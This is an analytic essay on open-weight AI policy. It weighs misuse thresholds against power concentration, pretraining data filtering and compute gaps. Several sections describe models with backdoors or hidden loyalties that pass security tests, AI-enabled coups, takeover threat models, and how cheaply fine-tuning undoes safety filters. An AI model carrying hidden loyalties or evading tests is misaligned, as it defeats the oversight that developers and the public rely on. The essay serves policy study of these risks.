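### Amodei's case for testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He denied that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and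 universities, would be exempt.

Amodei's answer to premise 2 is to test each model to see whether its risks are manageable, so developers wouldn't automatically withhold weights above some level of general ability. He also mentions research on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. If developers could separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of a model, they could keep publishing weights after *M*. Such separation seems more feasible for biology than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

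But premise 2 still holds for any model that fails the tests, and one may fail soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei's support for models without dangerous capabilities might then cover only models well behind the frontier. The AI Frontiers author would also accept mandatory third-party testing, so the two disagree less about tests than about how much evidence of danger should keep a model closed.

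Amodei attacks premise 5 more directly. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret for its army and security services. This is a good objection to relying on open models for defence, because a weaker model that everyone can download won't stop an army with a stronger one.

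But it doesn't answer the worry about a handful of companies, and Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that he is really worried about capability in "the wrong state's hands", which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. His remedies might also weaken the counterweight even without a ban. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He acknowledges that many of the companies doing this release open weights, so a successful crackdown would probably lengthen *L*.

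Amodei also challenges premise 6. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander shares the fear behind the argument. He thinks open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", although he doubts that open release can last. He doesn't want to ban open release now, and he gives different reasons for the risk of AI systems escaping human control and the risk of people misusing them.

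On loss of control, he relies on the leading closed models' head start over open ones, which he puts at about six months. If they are safe, their developers will have those months to warn everyone and prepare before an equally capable open model arrives. The warning may be shorter than he thinks, since *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites a figure of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. The lag has not always been steady. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch report that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A longer lag makes open release safer but also makes open models a weaker counterweight.

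Alexander expects small misuse disasters to come before large ones. Governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly once somebody gets hurt, so he would wait for the first serious hack or minor attack. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Going from the first level to the second is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, so if effectiveness doubled every month, governments would have about nine months to notice. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody might attempt an attack in that time, but he thinks hacking would get governments' attention anyway.

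This challenges the timing in premise 2, since developers would keep publishing for a while after *M*. How much that helps the counterweight depends on how soon the first disaster happens. Suppose a ban that everyone obeys arrives *D* months after open models reach the misuse threshold. Open models then stop at *F(M + D)*, and they reach the level of *P* only if *D* is at least *P − M*. In the earlier example, with *M* in month 12, *P* in month 30 and a lag of six months, open models reach the threshold in month 18. If a disaster leads to a ban in month 21, they stop at 15 units, half the level that confers power. They would reach that level only if the ban came at least 18 months after they reached the threshold.

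A ban after a disaster could also be much broader than a threshold. Alexander himself predicts that if an AI-assisted anthrax attack killed even two people, the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything". If he is right, withholding a few dangerous models early may keep more of the others available.

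## The view that thresholds miss the capabilities that confer power

Another criticism of misuse thresholds is that they concern the wrong people. A misuse threshold depends on what a stranger could do with a model. But the people who lawfully hold the model, such as a company's managers or a government that has bought it, might gain a great deal of power without building a weapon or breaking a rule. They could replace staff whose cooperation they used to need, speed up their own research or persuade people on a huge scale. In that case *P* could arrive without *M*, and a developer's tests would give no warning.

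### Outsiders and holders

Suppose a minister wants to cancel the licences of newspapers that criticise him. He needs lawyers to draft the orders, clerks to process them and police to enforce them. Some will refuse, and others will tell a journalist. If a model can do the lawyers' and clerks' work, he needs far fewer people to cooperate. Nobody has stolen the model or bypassed its safeguards, and each task looks like ordinary office work.

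In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to the seizure of whole countries. Taking over a state used to require many supporters, especially soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that AI can shift power between people even when it behaves as its operators intend. This is a problem for developers, whose safeguards mostly target behaviour they don't want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) illustrates the risks of AI with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of these examples covers a company that becomes too powerful because its model works well. Some safeguards have also explicitly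 excluded threats from insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that one of its main security standards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

### Workforces loyal to a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three mechanisms. The simplest is a workforce of AI systems that obeys only the person at the top. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a leader who replaces them with machines that always follow orders no longer has to worry about refusal.

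Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main framework has a threshold that would detect a loyal AI workforce. Capability tests can't detect loyalty because it isn't a capability, and developers generally want their models to do what the customer asks. The capability behind such a workforce is largely cognitive labour, which has no threshold. Anthropic's automated-research threshold mentions robotics and weapons development, but the company doesn't yet test for them. California's law covers crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so it might not apply to a coup in which a general commands and oversees the machines.

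*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version with no plotters. It argues that economies and states have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, because those that resist lose out. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content. This would not trigger any existing threshold either, and publishing weights might not help. If every employer could download the same model, people might lose their influence even faster.

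### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI project could also train models that appear to serve their users but are secretly loyal to the head. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. Once AI systems do most of the work of training new models, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass that loyalty on to its successors.

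*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes such loyalties from two cruder kinds of tampering, ideological bias and backdoors. Ideological bias is fairly easy to detect. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that can stay dormant during tests and appear only in certain situations. Backdoors are already technically feasible, so a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

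Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering hidden loyalties. Its sabotage threshold includes systems that someone has deliberately directed towards sabotage. For models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

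The weak point is that Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A chief executive is also one of the people best placed to order that a hidden loyalty be built into a model. The board normally receives the assessment only after the two have approved it. Anthropic promises an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy of the report, but it is still the company's own account of itself.

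### Exclusive access

In the remaining mechanism, a few people in a company or government have sole use of a model that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion or hacking. They use it to build their power until they can take over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could acquire the intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that people associate with states, without the democratic checks. It adds that this could happen without anyone planning it. A government could come to rely on a company's systems for critical operations and give the company power over it without intending to.

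Existing thresholds would catch much of this. Exceptional hacking ability would make a model Critical under OpenAI's framework, and help with novel biological weapons would cross a threshold at either company. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, though OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. But companies usually respond to a misuse threshold by restricting what outsiders can do with the model, which makes insiders' access more exclusive. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up. Such a pause protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the models in its own work. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks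 seriously but objects that, in the name of safety, a few private companies are coming to decide "who can work at the frontier".

This criticism applies less to rules that also restrict the developer. Reaching OpenAI's Critical level can halt development, and Anthropic has promised to delay its own work in some cases where it is far ahead. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, Google DeepMind's updated framework covers internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. But the institute couldn't tell which body at the company could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

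Exclusive access matters more if growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose one country's economy takes four years to double, then two years, then one, and another country's does the same a year later. After four years the leader's economy is 19% larger, and after seven it is twice as large. With exponential growth at the initial rate, the difference would have stayed at 19%.

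### Published or kept closed

If a model confers power without crossing a misuse threshold, its developer may publish the weights or keep them. These outcomes do different kinds of damage, though critics of the thresholds often treat them as one problem.

If a developer publishes a model that can do most office work but is no help with weapons or hacking, companies and small countries gain the independence that the counterweight argument predicts. An authoritarian government gains it too, and can fine-tune the model to obey its leader. Publication therefore gives a loyal office workforce to rulers who have no AI company of their own. These rulers may gain more than their opponents do, because they already have police, records and data centres. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists a similar case, in which a government combines AI with its security apparatus to repress its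 citizens.

The developer might instead keep the model closed for an ordinary business reason: it can do the work of rivals' staff, so sharing it would give away an advantage. This is legal, and since the model has crossed no threshold, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main framework requires the company to explain the decision.

Even where a threshold exists, the public may learn little. Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in a prospectus, but Zinner found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had earlier read an unredacted version of the company's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, and thought the public version understated it. Anthropic said its redactions were meant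 to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive explains the redactions.

Anthropic does at least promise to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. A model that was only good at office work wouldn't trigger this. There also seems to be little public oversight to fill the gap. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes an accord that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

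A new release threshold for power would therefore help with only one of these outcomes. It could stop a developer from publishing a model that would strengthen an authoritarian state. A developer that already wanted to keep the model to itself could use the threshold to justify doing so.

### Whether a model is enough

The most serious objection is that a model alone doesn't make anyone powerful. Whoever holds it also needs computing power, money and institutions that will act for them, all of which are scarce. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that when many people have the same AI, those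 with the most capital get most of the benefit.

Taking over a state may be harder still. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks that people who worry about AI safety greatly underestimate how hard it is to seize military power. He is writing about AI systems acting on their own, and human plotters would have some advantages over such systems, such as legal authority and friends in the army. But a company's managers would have fewer of these advantages than a president.

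In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the blogger nonplus (2026) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Heads of government play a part in most of that risk. The two most likely cases are that an autocratic state pulls ahead of the democracies in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government could see the danger and stop them. Nonplus says these numbers rest largely on gut feeling, but the reason for the lower company figure is plausible.

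This objection weakens the case against companies acting alone. It does little to defend the thresholds, because the companies with the best models usually also have money and computing power, and a head of government already has the institutions. It also counts against open weights as a remedy. If chips and capital decide who becomes powerful, publishing a model shares the resource that is easiest to copy without changing who holds the scarce ones.

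*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also reasonably argues that concentrated influence isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one should explain how it becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. For coups, Davidson and colleagues answer that correction depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace them. This answer is less convincing for a company that merely wins one market after another, since voters, courts and tax authorities would still be there.

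### Whether other rules already cover it

Defenders of the frameworks can also reply that they were not designed to deal with politics. Anthropic writes that its policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that its usage rules and research on social impacts address other concerns. This is somewhat reasonable, because a company is a poor judge of whether it has become too powerful. But Anthropic's own definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a sudden shift in power between countries could easily cause. Specialists also treat the subject as part of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a separate category for the concentration of power among those who own or can use powerful AI.

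Competition and election law cover some of the problem, such as a company that uses its position to shut rivals out, or one that breaks campaign finance rules. But American competition law doesn't forbid a company from becoming dominant by offering a better product, and enforcement is slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had acted illegally. If AI progress became twice as fast, a case that long would span about eight years of progress at the old rate.

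The law offers even less protection in the cases nonplus considers most likely, because a head of government has great influence over who enforces it. Release thresholds wouldn't help much either, because a president working with a leading AI company could use its best models without the company ever releasing them.

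## The view that one general capability crosses both lines

Misuse thresholds are badly placed only if a model can become dangerous long before or long after it becomes powerful. Another view is that both happen at about the same time, because improvements in planning, programming and scientific reasoning make models better at hacking, biology and AI research together. If so, a model that could design a new pathogen or break into well-defended software would also be close to being able to do an AI researcher's job. In the earlier scheme, *M* and *P* would nearly coincide, leaving almost no window in which a model was powerful but still safe to publish.

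The tasks do have a lot in common. A model attacking a hardened network has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it is weak, write a program to test the guess and try something else when that fails. An AI researcher diagnosing a training run that went wrong works in much the same way. Designing a pathogen takes less programming, but it also requires making long plans and interpreting ambiguous results.

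Automated AI research would also bring the dates closer together, since Anthropic expects it could make the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". So if automated research confers power, *M* can't come long after *P*. But *M* could still come long before *P*, as supporters of open weights fear.

The view is more convincing for the higher misuse thresholds than for the lower ones. Replacing a world-leading weapons specialist may well take as much ability as replacing an AI researcher. Helping a science graduate make a known weapon probably takes less ability, but that ability is already enough to rule out open release.

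### What benchmark scores have in common

The main evidence for a general capability comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that people use to compare models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how much of a model's performance a single number could predict. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumed that

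*score = σ(α(C − D))*

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The single number worked fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) in the length of tasks models could complete, measured by the time people need for them. The median benchmark accounted for 62%.

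Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, using a measure that equals 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test would.

Ho and colleagues found exceptions in Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that used images. Researchers also disagree about how many general abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Ilic found a single factor in language models, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

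Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to sixteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Even without this effect, a correlation wouldn't explain why abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all tasks together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. As slight evidence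 for the contingent world, the essay notes that Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean that a model crosses both lines at once. Suppose the misuse line is at capability *m*, the power line is at *p*, and the frontier gains *r* units a year. The frontier then crosses the two lines (*p − m*)/*r* years apart, even if one number predicts every score perfectly. Ho and colleagues estimate *r* at 0.55 and put GPT-5 about 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. If the lines were that far apart, the frontier would take about a year to go from one to the other, or six months if automated research doubled the rate. Nobody knows where *m* and *p* are on this scale, so the benchmark data support the claim that the abilities rise together, but not that *M* and *P* coincide.

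### Leaving the dangerous part out

The main objection to this view is that a developer could build a model with the general ability but without the dangerous knowledge. This should be possible in the contingent world, since few customers will pay for help with lethal viruses. The usual method is to filter the pretraining data, the text a model learns from before any fine-tuning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They worked with biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their full procedure had four steps:

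1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, scored the remaining documents and rejected those above a cutoff.
4. The team trained a new model from scratch on what was left, repeating a little of it so that the model saw as much text as an unfiltered one.

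The milder of the two filters used the classifier only in the last stage of training. The stricter one never used it and removed every document the word search caught, about 8% in the main stage and 9% in the last. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

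The filter failed when O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer. Adding one of the later suppression methods helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right passage doesn't need the model much. This is a fair reply for exam questions that one paragraph can answer, but it is less convincing for a real weapons project, where a strong model might combine dozens of papers that the user couldn't follow. The models in the experiment were also weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions are very different from laboratory work.

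### What it costs to undo a filter

In most later studies, filtering also reduced the unwanted knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, and it kept its useful abilities.

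Filtering also seems to work better on larger models, at least at the sizes researchers have tried. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It also lost a little knowledge of related biology. They caution that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

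The evidence on durability is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins left out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in a model with 3 billion weights. They also calculate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

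Data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. But this obstacle doesn't apply to viral proteins, because most of the sequences are already public.

Developers may be able to make the attack more expensive. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. At 1 billion weights, the model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to regain the medical knowledge as a model whose training data had only been filtered. If the same ratio held for the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, an attack costing $100 would instead cost about $2,000, which wouldn't deter a serious group.

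Only one person has to do the work of restoring the filtered knowledge, because that person can then publish the altered model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A filter therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, not just the average terrorist.

There is little public evidence on how well filtering works in commercial models. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered its open-weight model's training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Casper and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering ineffective. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

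### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not on general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Much of the biology that worries developers is of the first kind. A fairly small number of papers describe how to modify a particular virus, and a model can learn to keep accounts or repair software without them.

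Hacking draws much more on general skill. Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 characters and then copies in whatever the user types. Someone who types 200 may overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the program. To find this flaw, a model has to follow the input through the code and notice that nothing checks its length. A programmer does the same when looking for the cause of a crash. A developer could filter every hacking manual out of the training data and the model might still find the flaw. Filtering out the code it learned this skill from would leave a model that couldn't program, and few people would want such a model.

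Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a possible way round this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add small modules to a model and train each one on a specialist subject, while limiting how much that subject changes the rest of the model. The developer can then delete a module before release. One training run produces versions with different abilities, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five models on filtered data. Cybersecurity was one of their four subjects, and deleting its module worked about as well as filtering the training data.

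This is weaker evidence about hacking than it seems. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted research papers on cybersecurity, not whether it could break into computer systems. Their attempts to restore the deleted knowledge also used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Whether filtering can limit offensive hacking is still an open question for Casper and colleagues, because offensive hacking is so closely tied to defensive work.

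AI research also depends heavily on programming, so a developer probably can't remove a model's hacking ability without weakening its ability to do AI research. The idea of a single general capability therefore seems roughly right for hacking and AI research. It seems weaker for biology, because filtering the training data can produce a model that is good at most things but lacks knowledge of biology, at least until someone fine-tunes it.

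### Where open models would stop

The date *M* is the earliest of several dates, because a developer stops publishing when a model crosses any misuse threshold. If biology and hacking are the only misuse risks considered, *M* is the earlier of *M*(bio) and *M*(cyber). A lasting filter would remove *M*(bio) from the comparison.

In the earlier invented example, the frontier gains one unit of capability a month and open models follow six months behind. Suppose the frontier crosses the biological line in month 12, the cyber line in month 28 and the power line in month 30. If filtering fails, open models stop just short of 12 units. If it works, they continue to just short of 28 units, around month 34. They would contain little knowledge of dangerous viruses, which would matter to some vaccine researchers, but they could do nearly everything else the frontier could do shortly before *P*. Most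 people who want a counterweight would be much better off with such a model than with one that stopped at 12 units.

Removing the biology would help open models less if the cyber line came early. If that line were in month 15, they would gain only three more units. Developers would then have to find a way to separate hacking from programming, or accept the risk of publishing models that can hack. Governments might also object to publication because hacking ability is a source of state power.

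General capability could also weaken the biological filter. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some attackers currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. An open model that was nearly able to do AI research could supply that skill by collecting the missing papers, preparing the data and running the training. The filter would then become easier to undo as open models approached *P*, which is also when they would be most useful as a counterweight.

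## Absolute capability or relative lead

Instructions for making a nerve agent are at least as dangerous when everyone has them as when one person does. A developer can therefore set a misuse threshold at a fixed level of capability and test a model against it without knowing what other models can do. Competitive advantage, however, depends on what rivals have. An investment firm can make a fortune with a model that forecasts prices slightly better than any other, but it loses that advantage if every firm has the same model. A test for this kind of power would have to compare the model with rivals' models, and the result could change as soon as a rival released a better one.

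How good an open model has to be depends on whether power comes from absolute capability or a relative lead. If power is relative, an open model works as a counterweight only while it stays close to the frontier. If people mainly need a model that is good enough to run their own affairs, an open model can still protect them after it stops improving. For example, a hospital that uses an open model to keep its records can continue to do so after somebody else builds a better one.

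Some unwelcome forms of power also depend on absolute capability. A minister who replaces his clerks with a model no longer needs their cooperation, whether or not other ministers have the same model. Even when a capability is spread so evenly that no rival has an advantage over the others, each still has an advantage over the people they no longer need.

### Bostrom's definition and later changes

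Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his argument that this depends on how far ahead the leading project is. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead could be decisive if AI improved fast enough, because the leader might reach superintelligence while a project that started just behind it was still far inferior.

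Grace adds that a model could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, as long as its copies worked for many different owners. She considers this the usual outcome for new technology. In the same post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains that a small group usually does better by selling its technology than by hoarding it, and that the rest of the world can do far more research than the group can. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and even that would bring it to only $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output. A company with $100 billion to spend would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same level, so the argument is less reassuring about very large companies.

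Later writers added economic routes to dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead, in which the leader puts its AI to work, reinvests the gains and pulls further ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds to Bostrom's idea the condition that other actors don't check the leader quickly.

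EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explicitly treats the concept as relative, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. This is a reason to expect *M* before *P*. The capability needed for dominance rises whenever rivals get stronger, while the capability needed to cause a disaster stays roughly the same unless defences improve.

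### How the same lag becomes a larger lead

A lag is a length of time, so it has to be converted into a difference in capability before anyone can judge how much power it gives the leader. Assume that capability is something that can double, such as the amount of useful work a model does per chip. If it doubles every *d* months and the followers are on the same path *L* months behind, then

*lead = 2^(L/d)*

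In a hypothetical example, capability doubles every six months and the followers are six months behind, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. Then the leader's doubling time falls to three months, perhaps because its models have started to do its research. This doubling of pace is close to METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic. The size of the lead a year later depends on whether the followers speed up too.

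| Who speeds up | Leader's capability compared with followers', a year later | Time followers then need to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 times | 6 months |
| Everyone at once | 2 times | 3 months |
| The leader, and the followers six months later | 4 times | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 8 times | 18 months |

If the followers speed up six months after the leader, the time lag is the same as before, but the leader is two doublings ahead instead of one. If only the leader speeds up, it doubles four times in the year while the followers double twice. Its lead then keeps doubling every six months, and the time lag grows by a month every month.

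Rivals could also combine against the leader. Suppose three followers could pool their capabilities perfectly. If the leader were twice as capable as each of them, together they would have one and a half times the leader's capability. At a factor of 4 they would have three quarters of it, and at a factor of 8, three eighths. Real allies would do worse, since they have to agree on what to do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues against the view that such coalitions would always hold the leader back. He reasons that a thirty-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate the world once the Industrial Revolution had begun. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

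Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind. The wind stands for discoveries that anyone can use. A project that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research will therefore find it hard to stay years ahead as research speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

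The correction helps the case for open weights. If a leader's models do its research, publishing them lets others speed up their research too, which moves the example from the bottom row of the table towards the row above. A misuse threshold that keeps those models private has the opposite effect.

### The same weights on more chips

A downloaded model has no effect until someone runs it, and running it takes chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that power will depend both on how capable AI systems are and on how many chips are available to run them. Many capable AI agents together can rival a skilled workforce, so whoever owns the chips can turn capital into labour.

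A study by Epoch AI gives an idea of how much the number of chips can differ between data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. From satellite images of the cooling units, they estimated how much heat the site could remove and therefore how much power its servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

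If both sites ran the same open model and the work it did was proportional to the number of chips, Colossus 2 would do 14 times as much work as Horinger. If Colossus 2 ran a private model that did twice as much work per chip, as in the six-month example, it would do 28 times as much. Publishing that model would bring the difference back to 14-fold, but no release of weights could reduce it further. The model matters more if only the leader speeds up. After two years the leader's model would be 32 times as capable and the difference would be 448-fold, which publishing the model would reduce to 14-fold.

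The proportional assumption is crude because more chips can't always make up for a weaker model. If one copy of a model can't solve a problem, a million copies may not solve it either. On such problems, publishing the better model would help even someone with few chips.

Misuse often takes much less computing power than economic dominance. Someone who wants advice on making a weapon needs one copy of a model, perhaps for a few weeks. A company that wants to replace a country's office staff needs millions of copies running every day. Publishing weights therefore spreads the ability to misuse a model more evenly than it spreads power. This seriously weakens the counterweight argument, except for people who only want enough AI to run their own hospital or business.

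Comparing two data centres also overstates the difference between their countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But renting chips brings back the dependence that open weights were supposed to end. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that in November the US government and American AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

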